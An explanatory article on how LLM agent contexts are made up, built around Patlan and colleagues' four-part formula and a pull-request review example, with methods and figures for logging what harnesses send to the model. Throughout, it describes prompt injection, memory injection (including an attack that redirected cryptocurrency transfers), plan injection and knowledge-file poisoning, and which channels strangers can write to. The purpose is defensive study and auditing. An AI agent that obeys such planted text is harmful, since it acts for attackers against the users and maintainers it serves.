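# Breaking down what an LLM agent reads at each step: prompt, data, knowledge and history

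## What an agent reads at each step

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with software that lets it use tools, such as web search or a command line, and act on the results. People use agents to write and check code, answer email, browse the web or trade cryptocurrency. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It carries out the actions the model requests and, before each call to the model, assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive.

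An agent's next action depends largely on its context, and much of that context comes from people other than the user, such as those who write web pages, send emails or contribute to a code base. To find out how a stranger could steer an agent, one has to identify who wrote each part of the context. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four parts: the user's prompt, data the agent has just fetched, stored knowledge, and the history of earlier exchanges.

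### Why the harness rebuilds the context

A trained model is a very large, fixed set of numbers called weights. Each call uses the weights to compute an output from the input text and leaves them unchanged, so nothing carries over to the next call unless it is included in that call's input. A conversation that looks continuous to the user is therefore a series of separate calls, each of which includes the conversation so far.

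Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call the Claude models from their own programs, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the full history with every request. The developer may also write Claude's earlier replies in that history themselves, and the model has no record of its own to compare them with. OpenAI likewise describes each text request to its models as "independent and stateless".

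Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers. A developer who uses OpenAI's models can send the identifier of the previous response instead of the whole conversation, though OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments that models read) as input. Anthropic launched a similar service, message threads, in beta on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A thread expires five minutes after its last request. These services change who stores the conversation and how much of it travels over the network, but the model's weights still retain none of it, so the service has to supply the earlier text again with each request.

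### The agent loop, and a pull request in three steps

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness sends the context to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the context, and sends the longer context to the model. This repeats until the model responds with a message for the user. A step is one call to the model and the action that follows, and a single user request can set off hundreds of steps.

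Codex fills a good part of the context before it adds the user's first message. The context starts with a system message from OpenAI's server, tool definitions and model-specific instructions. Codex then adds the rules of the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent runs commands. The rules cover which folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network and when it must ask for permission. After these, Codex adds any standing instructions, which it gathers from several sources, and a note of the current folder.

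Suppose a project maintainer uses an agent of this kind to review a pull request, which is a proposal to change a shared code base. A pull request consists of the changed lines and a description of their purpose, and a maintainer accepts or rejects it. On many public projects anyone may open one, so *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a security study of twelve agent harnesses, lists pull requests among the material that an outside attacker can control. In this example, the maintainer has never met the contributor and types: "Review this pull request and tell me whether we can merge it." The agent needs three steps.

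| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (p) | The maintainer's request | The same request | The same request |
| Incoming data (d) | None yet | The pull request: title, description, changed lines | Output of the project's tests |
| Stored knowledge (k) | System prompt, tool descriptions, sandbox rules, the project's instruction file, note of the current folder | Unchanged | Unchanged |
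| Interaction history (h) | Notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions | The notes, and the call that fetched the pull request | The notes, the first call, the text of the pull request, and the call that ran the tests |
| Action | Fetch the pull request | Run the tests on the changed code | Write the review |

At each step the harness sends the whole previous context followed by the new items, so the old text is an exact prefix of the new text. Bolin explains that this lets a provider reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged prefix, so the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. The model receives the same text with or without this reuse.

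The list can't grow indefinitely, because a model accepts only a limited number of tokens in one call (its context window). When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated list with a shorter one. Late in a long review, the model may therefore be working from a condensed version of the early steps.

### The four parts as a formula

Patlan and colleagues, at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, wrote their formula in March 2025 while studying agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. They focused on ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose bots, according to the paper, managed more than $25 million in assets. Blockchain transfers can't be reversed, so one manipulated decision can mean a permanent loss. Earlier research had covered attacks through malicious prompts and malicious web content. ElizaOS agents also store past conversations and read them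 again later, so an attacker could manipulate them through that record too. The researchers wanted a single description of the threat that covered all three kinds of attack.

They write the context at step t as

c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

where p_t is the user's prompt, d_t is external data such as the answer to a database query, k is static knowledge and h_t is the interaction history. The letter k has no subscript because the authors treat it as the same at every step. In the version of the paper for the preproceedings of the conference Financial Cryptography 2026, Patlan and colleagues give the four parts in words only. There k is knowledge that the developer provides, and h takes in both persistent memory and the short-term record.

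Bolin, like many engineers, uses "prompt" for the entire text that the model receives, but in the formula it covers only what the user asks. The developer's system prompt belongs to k, despite its name. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on web-browsing agents, adopts the formula and explicitly places the system prompt in k. For one agent, it also adds the agent's plan as a fifth part.

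A second expression gives the decision rule:

M: C → Δ(A), with P(a | c) = M(c)

M is the decision engine, which in an LLM agent is essentially the model. C is the set of possible contexts, A is the set of possible sequences of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over A. So M takes a context and returns a probability for every sequence of actions. In an invented example, at step 1 of the review M might assign 0.90 to fetching the pull request, 0.07 to listing the project's files first and 0.03 to asking the maintainer a question. In Patlan and colleagues' definition, the agent then takes the most probable sequence, a_t = arg max P(a | c_t).

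Real harnesses don't always follow this rule strictly. Codex samples the model's output, so it can take a less probable action, and the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. With sampling, an attacker benefits from any increase in the probability of the desired action, whereas the strict rule would require making it the most probable one. The harness may also check the chosen action before executing it, for example by asking the user for approval.

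The third expression is the update:

c_{t+1} = F(c_t, a_t)

The context and action at one step produce the next context. After step 1 of the review, F puts the pull request into d_2 and the call that fetched it into h_2. However, c_1 and a_1 alone do not determine the result, because the returned text depends on what the contributor wrote. Li and colleagues show this dependence explicitly in a similar update, C_{i+1} = C_i ∪ exec(T_i; E), which joins the old context with the output of the chosen tools T_i. The harness runs these tools in an environment E, which the contributor writes to.

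The update also moves text from one part to another. At step 2 the description of the pull request is incoming data, because the agent has just fetched it. At step 3 the test output is the new data, and the description belongs to the history. Patlan and colleagues say only that new conversation joins h and that d may receive fresh data. They don't say what happens to the old data, but a harness like Codex keeps sending it as part of the record. The description's text and its place in the context stay the same. Whether a passage belongs to d or h depends on how recently it arrived, regardless of who wrote it, and the model keeps reading the contributor's words for as long as the history contains them.

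The prompt also becomes history when the user sends a new one. If the maintainer answers the review with "Post that as a comment", that message becomes p, and the original request and the agent's review become history.

### Where an attacker can add text

Patlan and colleagues use the term context manipulation for an attack that changes any part of the context in order to change what the agent does. They write the attacker's addition as δ:

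c* = c_t ⊕ δ

The sign ⊕ stands for the insertion of malicious content into one or more parts. The attacker wants to make P(a* | c*) high for some action a* that would be unlikely under the clean context. The size of the change is limited to ‖δ‖ ≤ β. In the later version, Patlan and colleagues express this restriction more concretely, requiring the attacker's input to fit the interface of the part it enters. The contributor to our code base can write almost anything in the description of a pull request, but can't use that form to rewrite the maintainer's request.

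Adding δ to p, d or h yields three classes of attack. In direct prompt injection the malicious instructions are in the prompt itself:

c* = (p_t ⊕ δ_p, d_t, k, h_t)

The maintainer has no obvious motive to attack her own agent, so in the review this attack would have to come from someone else whose words reach the agent as a request. It is a more likely threat to a bot that answers everyone in a chat room.

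In indirect prompt injection the attacker plants malicious text in data that the agent will fetch:

c* = (p_t, d_t ⊕ δ_d, k, h_t)

A contributor is attempting this when they write a sentence in the pull request description for the reviewing agent rather than the human reader. They need no access to the maintainer's machine or account.

Memory injection places false or malicious entries in the interaction history:

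c* = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t ⊕ δ_h)

For the reviewing agent, such an entry might be a saved note of an approval that the maintainer never gave. Patlan and colleagues describe two routes. With direct memory injection the attacker gains write access to the stored record, through misconfigured permissions, a compromised system or an insider. With indirect memory injection the attacker uses an ordinary prompt injection in an earlier round and relies on the agent to store the result, which they write as

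c* = (p_t, d_t, k, h_{t−1} ⊕ c*_{t−1})

Here the manipulated context from the previous step has entered the history. The second route requires much less of the attacker, who needs only the input channels that any prompt injection uses. The paper's attack on ElizaOS used this route to redirect transfers. A prompt injection typically aims for an immediate effect, whereas an indirect memory injection should provoke little or no reaction when it is stored and take effect when a later request retrieves it.

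Read literally, that last expression also covers a malicious pull request at step 3 of the review, because its text is part of the history by then. The preproceedings version is narrower, since its malicious input comes from a prior session. It also uses two headings, one for direct and indirect prompt injection and one for memory injection.

None of the classes adds a δ to k. The paper mentions attacks that poison an agent's knowledge base, but only as related work by others.

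### Message roles

Each passage belongs to one of the four parts, but it also has a label that the model does receive, the message role, which indicates how much authority the passage has. OpenAI uses five roles, from highest to lowest authority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The assistant role marks the model's own earlier output, and the tool role marks the results of tool calls. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google have four roles in a similar order.

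Providers defined these roles to reduce indirect prompt injection. If a web page's text had the same role as the user's request, the model would have little basis for choosing between them when they conflicted. Providers therefore trained their models to prioritize the higher role when instructions conflict. This is a learned tendency, so text in a low role can still influence what the model does.

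The harness assigns the roles, and they do not match the four parts. Codex gives the user role to the user's request, some of the standing instructions and the note of the current folder, so p and part of k reach the model under the same label. In a test run that Patlan and colleagues print, text from the agent's memory arrives as a second user-role message directly after the genuine request, so an entry in h has the same nominal authority as p. The pull request comes in as a tool result, the role with the least authority, and keeps that role after it moves from d to h, as long as the harness resends it unaltered.

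## Recording the text the model receives

Users see little of an agent's context on the screen. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, shows a simulated session and marks how much of each item appears in the terminal. The system prompt, the agent's saved notes, the project's instruction file and the list of skills (short instruction files for particular tasks) don't appear. When the agent reads a source file, the user sees one line with the file's name, while the model receives the full text, 2,400 tokens in one case. To find out what an agent reads, one has to capture the request the harness sends to the model at each step.

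### Documentation, code and logs

The vendor's documentation is the quickest place to look, but it is rarely complete. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) observe in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that developers have no standard way to describe a context and rely on informal prose, improvised diagrams or the code itself. Li and colleagues found that vendors often don't disclose which sources a harness can load, when it loads them or in which role. Vendors typically don't document information about the environment, such as a list of the project's files, although Anthropic's page mentions that Claude Code loads recent commit messages (the notes programmers attach to their changes).

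Documentation also goes out of date. In January 2026 Bolin described Codex requests with separate fields for the tool definitions and the base instructions. 0xkato's *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, a blog post based on recordings of Codex 0.145.0, reports that both are inside the list of messages.

The harness's code shows when each file or setting enters the context, including under conditions that a particular session never meets. Reading it is slow. Li and colleagues spent 40 person-hours listing the context sources of two harnesses by hand. It also requires access to the code. Claude Code is proprietary, so they worked from a file in its official package.

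A log of an agent's requests contains the exact text sent to the model in one run. 0xkato used Codex's setting for choosing another model provider to send requests to a small server on the same machine. The server saved each request and returned a fixed reply without calling a model. Li and colleagues changed each harness's code to print every request before sending it. Claude Code saves complete requests and responses to a folder if the user sets the variable OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES, according to a setup guide by the security-monitoring company Panther. Claude Code's /context command provides a rough check by breaking down the current context by category and listing the instruction and memory files in it.

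Logs cover only the sources that were active in the recorded session. If a skill folder is empty, it won't appear in the logs, though you could see in the code that the harness searches it. The recording method can also change the context. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some clients send a larger block of tool descriptions when the address isn't the provider's official one. Codex normally condenses a long conversation through a special OpenAI service, but with 0xkato's server it wrote its own summary request. Logging at least one session with the real provider is therefore worthwhile.

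### Marker strings and three launches

To check which sources reach the model, a tester can put a unique random string in each candidate source, start the agent with a harmless request and search the log for the strings. Searching for a file's ordinary text can mislead, because two files may contain the same sentence and the harness may shorten what it loads. If the instruction file's string appears in the log, the file reaches the model, and the role label on the message containing the string shows the role in which the file's text arrives.

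0xkato put 100 unique markers into an instruction file in a project's top folder and another 100 into one in a subfolder. When Codex started in the top folder, the request contained all the markers from the top file and none from the other. When it started in the subfolder, the request contained all 200. The maintainer should therefore run the test from the folder where she normally starts her agent. Putting many markers in one passage also shows whether the passage was shortened. Of 5,000 markers in an overlong tool description, 1,046 reached the model's endpoint.

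Finding a source's scope takes three launches with the markers in place, two in the same project and one in a different folder. If a marker appears in all three, its source reaches all of the user's projects. If it appears only in the two launches from the same project, the source belongs to that project. If it appears only in the first launch, or changes in later ones, the source belongs to a single session. In the pull request review, a marker in the project's instruction file would appear in two launches, a marker in a memory file in the maintainer's home folder would appear in all three, and a marker in her typed request would appear only in the first.

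Li and colleagues automated this procedure in a tool called CORA (Context Risk Analyzer). First, an LLM agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, searches the harness's code for the main loop, the point where start-up ends, and the request fields that correspond to each role. It then lists candidate sources, each with a claimed role and scope.

A language model can invent a source or get its role wrong, so CORA tests each candidate. An agent writes a recipe for the test environment, which might involve creating a file, adding a skill or starting a local tool server. Ordinary software follows the recipe, inserts a random marker and searches the captured requests for it. The agent never receives the marker, so it can't produce a false confirmation by writing the marker into a request.

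A missing marker is weaker evidence than one that appears, because the harness may load the source only when the user has installed a certain plugin or started the program with a certain option. But a short marker may get through where a paragraph would not, since some folder names and environment variables accept only short values.

### The sources of twelve harnesses

CORA identified 463 context sources in the twelve harnesses and verified 282 of them at the model's endpoint. It set aside 161 because their content was fixed or seemed to leave too little room for added text, and it failed to build a working test for the other 20. Each harness had 15 to 41 verified sources, averaging 23.5.

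| Harness | Version tested | Verified sources | Of these, in the system role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 2026.4.12 | 41 | 33 |
| Goose | 1.30.0 | 29 | 23 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.39.0-nightly | 27 | 17 |
| Pi-mono | 0.67.68 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenCode | 1.4.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Hermes Agent | 0.9.0 | 24 | 15 |
| Cline | 3.77.0 | 22 | 9 |
| Codex | 0.120.0 | 20 | 12 |
| Qwen Code | 0.14.4 | 20 | 13 |
| Kimi CLI | 1.33.0 | 17 | 11 |
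| Aider | 0.86.3.dev | 16 | 9 |
| Claude Code | 2.1.88 | 15 | 11 |

Of the 282 verified sources, 183 entered the context in the system role, 60 in the user role, 9 in the assistant role and 30 in the tool role. The tally has no separate entry for the developer role. Configuration files accounted for 97 sources, third-party components such as skills and tool servers for 79, memory and instruction files for 68, and environment information for 38. Most sources (181) applied to one project, 74 applied to all of a user's projects, and 27 lasted for one session.

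These figures count sources rather than the amount of text, so a one-line setting counts as much as a long instruction file. CORA also counts a file once for each place from which the harness may load it. It excludes some sources, including built-in instructions, which can be among the longest passages in a context. A context inventory still needs a row for built-in instructions.

The role given to a project's instruction file can also differ between harnesses. Codex and Claude Code give it the user role, whereas Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code give it the system role. A maintainer who changes harness therefore has to record the text again.

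Li and colleagues measured CORA's accuracy by comparing its output with their manual lists of sources for Codex and Gemini CLI. They calculated its precision, the share of reported sources that were real, and its recall, the share of listed sources that it found. For Codex, CORA found 28 of 30 sources and reported no false ones, so its precision was 100% and its recall 93%. For Gemini CLI, it found 38 of 42 and reported one false source, so its precision was 97% and its recall 90%.

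The researchers also reviewed the 161 sources that CORA had set aside, and judged five of those decisions wrong. One involved the environment variable from which Aider reads the user's language. CORA had treated the setting as too short to hold a sentence, but Aider's checks accept a sentence.

The recall figures are only as accurate as the manual lists, which may also have gaps, and the researchers made no such list for the other ten harnesses. Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released new versions in response to the study, so a recording should include the harness's version number.

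### An inventory for the pull request review

Suppose the maintainer logs step 3 of the review, when the agent has the test results and is about to write its verdict. She divides the request into passages and notes the size, role and scope of each. The token counts, roles and scopes below are invented, though the roles and scopes resemble those in real harnesses.

| Passage | Tokens | Share | Role | Scope |
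|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 12,000 | 30% | System | All projects |
| Project instruction file | 2,000 | 5% | User | This project |
| Skill descriptions | 1,000 | 2.5% | System | All projects |
| Commit messages and environment information | 500 | 1.25% | System | This project or session |
| Saved memory summary | 1,500 | 3.75% | User | All projects |
| User request | 100 | 0.25% | User | This session |
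| Earlier turns: old tool results | 12,000 | 30% | Tool | This session |
| Earlier turns: the agent's messages and tool calls | 3,900 | 9.75% | Assistant | This session |
| Newest tool result | 7,000 | 17.5% | Tool | This session |
| **Total** | **40,000** | **100%** | | |

The earlier turns total 15,900 tokens, including the old tool results, which are the text of the pull request. The newest tool result is the test output. The old and new tool results together make up 19,000 tokens, nearly half of the context, while the maintainer's own request is 100 tokens. The log also includes skill descriptions and commit messages, which she could easily have left out of a list written from memory.

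A complete inventory also has a column for who could have written or changed each passage. A captured request labels each message with a role but doesn't include the author's name, so for the pull request, the maintainer has to trace the text back to the website it came from and find out who is allowed to edit it there.

### How real agents' tokens divide

0xkato recorded what Codex sent to the model when asked to "Reply with pong." in an empty project. The text came to about 9,435 tokens, including 3,942 for tool descriptions (42%), 3,729 for the main instructions (40%) and 25 for the user's message (0.3%). These counts are local estimates, not the provider's, and the project had no instruction file.

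0xkato also recorded ten requests during a small bug fix. They grew from 9,815 to 11,889 tokens, so the text of the first request still made up more than four fifths of the last one. The actions were scripted, and a real session would add more text at each step. In another test, a command returned 10,000 lines. Even after Codex shortened this output, it increased the request from 9,584 to 25,835 tokens and made up nearly two thirds of the new total.

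The amount of text in tool descriptions varies widely between setups. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* measured a gateway, a program between the harness and the model, that shortens the descriptions of tools irrelevant to the current task. In one session with tool servers connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools, this saved about 32,000 tokens per request, but it saved only 128 to 256 tokens for Codex, which had about nine tools. Some harnesses leave descriptions out until the agent needs them. When 0xkato connected two local MCP servers with seven tools, the first request contained none of the tools' names or descriptions. Claude Code lists only the names by default.

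*Local-Splitter* (2026), a study of ways to reduce token use, gives a typical range of 3,000 to 8,000 tokens for the system prompt alone in coding agents. Anthropic's simulated session has 4,200 tokens for the system prompt, 1,800 for the project's instruction file, 680 for saved notes and 45 for the user's request. Anthropic calls these numbers representative, but they don't come from a recorded session.

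Published token totals often don't measure the size of a single context. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a study of coding agents' tools, adds up the input tokens from all calls, each of which repeats the history. Counted this way, 0xkato's ten bug-fix requests total 108,578 tokens, although the largest has 11,889. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports how the tokens that models produced divide among reasoning, messages and tool calls, so its percentages don't apply to the context.

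### Signs of an incomplete record

If a session gets longer while the logged requests stay about the same size, the harness is probably sending only the new items. To recover the full context from such a log, one has to join the pieces in order. OpenAI's WebSocket mode, which keeps a connection open between calls, sends only new items. When Bolin described Codex in January, it still sent the whole history each time, but by May it had moved most of its traffic to WebSocket mode, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). In a separate test on coding tasks, published on InfoQ, an ordinary request was nearly ten times as large as a WebSocket one by the ninth turn.

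A developer can check the log against the provider's count of input tokens, which includes the earlier conversation. If the billed count is far above the log's own count, the log is missing text. A small difference is normal. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026), a study of the cost of retrieving stored documents, attributes a slight excess in its measurements to the role labels and separators around the messages.

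Some of the text never reaches the user's machine in readable form. A logged Codex request doesn't include the system message that OpenAI's server adds. The model's reasoning and OpenAI's condensed versions of long conversations appear in the log, but partly as encrypted blocks. These passages still belong in the inventory, with their content marked as unknown.

Usage monitoring, which many companies already have, doesn't replace logging the requests. Claude Code's monitoring data leaves out prompts and tool content by default. Anthropic warns that even with content turned on, Claude Code truncates values at 60 KB by default and records no output for tool calls that end in an error, though it does label truncated values with their original length.

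A log of the main conversation may also omit the work of subagents, helpers that the agent gives part of a task and that have their own contexts. In Anthropic's simulated session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. To show what the subagent read, the log also needs to include the subagent's requests.

A sudden drop in context size usually means the harness has condensed the conversation. In 0xkato's test, the context shrank from about 21,400 tokens to 9,500 when a short summary replaced a long tool result. After that, only the earlier requests contained the original text, so the maintainer should start recording at the first step and keep every request.

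## Sorting each passage into one of the four parts

The maintainer's inventory already lists the size, role and scope of each passage. The maintainer next adds a column for the part each passage belongs to. Patlan and colleagues define each part in a few words, which is enough to classify a typed request but not, say, a bug report the user pasted into it. Asking four questions in the following order settles most cases, and the first "yes" decides the part.

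1. Is the passage the user's current request? Then it is prompt (p).
2. Has it arrived from outside since the last call to the model, because the agent fetched it or a person supplied it? Then it is incoming data (d).
3. Does it record an earlier message, action or result, from this session or a previous one? Then it is interaction history (h).
4. Did the harness load it on its own as standing instructions or reference material? Then it is stored knowledge (k).

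The order matters for saved notes. The harness loads them at the start of a session, as it does an instruction file, but they belong to h because they record earlier sessions.

The questions apply to passages rather than whole messages because one message can contain several parts. Peleg Pelc and colleagues traced OpenCode's requests and found that the harness appends reminders about its planning mode to the user's latest message. The user's words are p and the reminder is k, although both have the user role. OpenClaw starts some tasks on a timer by inserting a fixed message in the user role. Nobody has asked for anything at that point, so p is empty and the message belongs to k.

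### Text that the harness loads

The system prompt and tool descriptions are both k, wherever the descriptions appear in the request. Choi, Kim and colleagues treat tool descriptions as part of the system prompt in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). Some newer interfaces have a separate field for tool descriptions, and the provider decides where their text goes in the context.

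The harness loads a skill's name and short description at the start, so they are k. It loads the body of the skill file only once the agent decides to use the skill. In OpenCode, the body comes back as the result of a tool call, so it is d when it arrives and h from the next step on. Reference documents can also be k or d, depending on how they arrive. They are k if the harness looks up documents that match the user's request and adds them without the agent asking, and d if the agent gets them by calling a search tool.

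Instruction files are k even when they arrive in the middle of a session. Claude Code, for example, loads a folder's CLAUDE.md once the agent touches something else in that folder, without the agent asking for it. Gemini CLI's instruction file, GEMINI.md, can contain both k and h. Users keep standing instructions in it, which are k, but according to Li and colleagues, the agent's memory tool also saves notes there, which are h. If the maintainer can't tell them apart, she should enter both letters.

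Environment information is the hardest to sort. The current folder, the date and the type of command line describe the setting in which the agent starts, so k is a reasonable place for them. Claude Code also runs several commands at launch and puts the five most recent commit messages into the system role. These messages could arguably go in d, k or h. The agent didn't fetch them, and nobody wrote them as instructions or reference material for it. They record earlier work, but not the agent's. Marking such a passage as disputed is more accurate than forcing it into one part.

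### A document pasted into the request

Suppose the maintainer pastes a contributor's bug report below her own request. The log records both as one message in the user role. Her request is p, but the bug report is d because it has just come in from outside, so it needs its own row.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this split because it traces each input to one or more sources, so a passage can have an origin other than the person who sent it. Putting the whole message in p would also mislabel an attack. If the contributor had hidden a malicious instruction in the bug report, it would count as direct prompt injection, even though the contributor had no access to the maintainer's keyboard. The model doesn't receive the inventory, however. It reads both texts under the user role and, unless the maintainer marks where the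 report begins, has to infer the boundary from the wording.

### The agent's reasoning, plan and summaries

Reasoning that the model produces during a call is output, not yet part of any context. It becomes h if the harness sends it back in later calls, which not all harnesses do. When Peleg Pelc and colleagues removed earlier reasoning from the history of a simple tool-using agent, the agent did worse on reasoning tasks and slightly better on coding tasks, so earlier reasoning is worth listing in the inventory.

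A plan also belongs to h, because the model wrote it at an earlier step. It should have its own row if the harness stores it separately and supplies it again at each step.

Summaries of earlier turns belong to the history part, h, whatever their message role. OpenClaw puts its summary in a user message, followed by an assistant reply. OpenCode inserts a user message to ask what has happened so far and puts the summary in the assistant message that follows. Sorting by role would put these two summaries in different parts.

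### Messages from other agents

Which part a passage belongs to depends on which agent's context it is in. In OpenCode and OpenClaw, the main agent calls a subagent the way it calls a tool. The subagent receives its task as if a user had typed it, so the task is prompt (p) in the subagent's context. The subagent returns its answer as a tool result, which is data (d) in the main agent's context. A message from a peer agent, which has no authority to assign work, is also data.

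*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, warns that faulty or malicious results can spread from one agent to the next. The inventory should therefore name the agent that sent a message and, where the logs allow it, the outside material that agent had read.

### Other ways to divide a context

Other researchers divide the context differently, usually because they have a different question in mind.

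The workshop paper by Patlan and colleagues keeps the four parts and adds a plan, P:

c_{i,t} = (p_i, d_{i,t}, k, h_{i,t}, P_i)

Here i is the session and t is the step. The paper adds the fifth part, the plan P, for Agent-E, a web-browsing agent in which one component plans and another operates the browser. Each Agent-E session is independent of earlier ones, so an attacker can't plant a false record of a past session. But the plan guides the agent throughout a session, and listing P separately distinguishes attacks that change it, which the paper calls plan injection. This five-part version suits any agent that stores its plan outside the conversation. The notation omits a step index for P, even though Agent-E's planner may revise the plan after every step.

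Siu and colleagues begin with three parts. The user's prompt p starts the task. The trajectory Tr is the list of actions so far, each paired with what came back. The memory M holds system prompts, user preferences and summaries of conversations. The model chooses its action a_t from these three:

a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

The trajectory holds all tool results, old and new, so text doesn't move to a different part as it gets older. A user's reply during a task also goes there. If the agent asks the maintainer whether to run the slow tests and she answers "yes", her answer goes in the trajectory, whereas in the four-part formula it would be the new p.

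They then add three things that the model may never read:

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

E_t is the state of the outside systems, such as whether someone has already merged the pull request. S_auth,t is the set of sources whose identity the system has confirmed at that moment, so a user who logs out leaves the set. G is a permission graph that records who may access or influence what. In the review, it would show that the contributor may edit the pull request's description but not the project's main branch.

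These additions make it possible to judge whether an action is legitimate, and Siu and colleagues use them to define four security properties. An instruction to delete a file may be legitimate in one run and an attack in another, even though the model reads the same words in both. The four parts contain only text, so they can't show that difference. However, M groups the developer's system prompt with the agent's saved summaries, even though they have very different authors.

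Choi and colleagues separate instructions from data, then divide the data into trusted and untrusted parts, D = (D_T, D_U). A single tool result can contain both. In an email, the sender's address and the message's identifier are trusted because the mail service sets them, while the subject and body are untrusted because the sender can write anything there. Similarly, in a pull request, the hosting site sets the contributor's account name, but the contributor writes the title and description. This breakdown is the best one for studying forged fields, where an attacker's text is mistaken for something the service wrote. It is less useful for finding out how a passage reached the context or how long it will remain there.

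Li and colleagues describe sources rather than parts. Each source S_k has three properties, its content s_k, its role ρ_k and its scope σ_k:

S_k = (s_k, ρ_k, σ_k)

Roles and scopes are both ordered, so one can tell when text has moved from a weaker position to a stronger one. Some sources load only at launch and others load during the run, but load time is not one of the three properties.

The Agentic Context Description Language, which Peleg Pelc and colleagues published in 2026, sorts text by how the harness obtains it. A piece of text can be a constant, a value from the harness's state, a value from the environment, an earlier reply by the model, or the result of a function applied to any of these. Anything that changes has a step number. The language also has loops and conditions, so a short description can show how a context grows and when the harness shortens it. This is useful for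 comparing two harnesses or explaining one to a colleague. It doesn't help find attackers, because a stranger's web page fetched by a tool counts as the harness's state, like the harness's settings.

The table shows where four passages from step 3 of the review would go. The roles and scopes come from the invented inventory.

| Breakdown | System prompt | Maintainer's request | Contributor's description | Contributor's account name |
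|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts | k | p | h | h |
| Siu and colleagues | Memory | Prompt | Trajectory | Trajectory |
| Choi and colleagues | Instruction | Instruction | Untrusted data | Trusted data |
| Li and colleagues | System role, all projects | User role, this session | Tool role, this session | Tool role, this session |
| Peleg Pelc and colleagues | Constant | Environment, step 1 | Harness state, step 1 | Harness state, step 1 |

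Shi and colleagues divide the agent's run into three stages, in which it forms a belief about the world, forms an intention to act, and meets the limits of its permissions. Their scheme helps in deciding where to place a check, but it can't be used to label passages in an inventory because it doesn't divide the text.

### Weak points of the four-part formula

The formula gives k no time index, but stored knowledge changes during a run in many harnesses. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and OpenClaw watch their skill folders and load any new or changed skill immediately. Cline reloads its memory files before every call to the model. Gemini CLI reloads the project's instruction files each time its memory tool saves something.

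This is easy to repair. Writing k_t instead of k gives

c_t = (p_t, d_t, k_t, h_t)

and the rest of the model still works, since the decision rule takes the whole context and the update rule can return a new k as readily as a new h. For the maintainer the repair means comparing the k rows of all three requests instead of copying them from the first.

The missing attack class for k is a more serious gap. Patlan and colleagues themselves mention a case in which attackers modified character files, which served as an agent's system prompts, in order to promote scam tokens. That is an attack on k, yet none of their three classes fits it. Their general definition does cover it, because it allows malicious content to enter any component of the context. The missing line would be

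c* = (p_t, d_t, k_t ⊕ δ_k, h_t)

The workshop paper explicitly rules out changes to the system prompt and the agent's code. It tests an attacker with very little access so that its results give a lower bound on the danger. That is a sound reason to leave k out of an experiment, but an inventory should still include it, because a coding agent may take its instruction file from the same code base that a stranger proposes to change.

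Another objection is that text moves from data (d) to history (h) just by getting older, as the contributor's description does between steps 2 and 3. Each part's share therefore depends on which request the maintainer logged, and attacks through data become harder to distinguish from attacks through history.

Distinguishing d from h is still useful in practice because the harness can remove a passage in d before the model reads it. Once the passage is in h, it may already have influenced an action or a later passage, so deleting it might not undo the damage. The history also contains both the record of the current session and notes from previous ones, which should be treated differently. An extra column for the session and step at which each passage arrived would separate them, and would show that the description at step 3 is the same text as at step 2.

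The limit on the attacker's addition, ‖δ‖ ≤ β, has no clear meaning for text, because Patlan and colleagues don't state how to measure δ. One could count characters, tokens or separate insertions, but none of these measures the effect on the reader. Deleting "not" from "do not merge" is a tiny change by any count, but it reverses the instruction. The sign ⊕ stands for inserting content, so it doesn't cover deletion. But an attacker can sometimes remove text by adding some. For example, Codex ignores a folder's normal instruction file if it finds an override file there.

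In their experiments, Patlan and colleagues set a simpler limit, on the number of insertions. In a test on web agents, they compared one malicious entry in the history with malicious text in a single retrieval and in every retrieval. Their measured success rates don't depend on any value of β. For a real agent, one can replace β with what each channel accepts, much as the later version of the paper does. A contributor trying to reach Claude Code through commit messages has at most five one-line entries, while a pull request description has room for many paragraphs.

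### The pull request, counted by part and by writer

The inventory for step 3 of the review came to 40,000 tokens. The maintainer's request is the prompt (p), and the newest tool result, the test output, is data (d). The system prompt, tool descriptions, project instruction file and skill descriptions are knowledge (k). The saved memory summary, old tool results and the agent's own messages and calls are history (h). The classification of commit messages and environment information is disputed.

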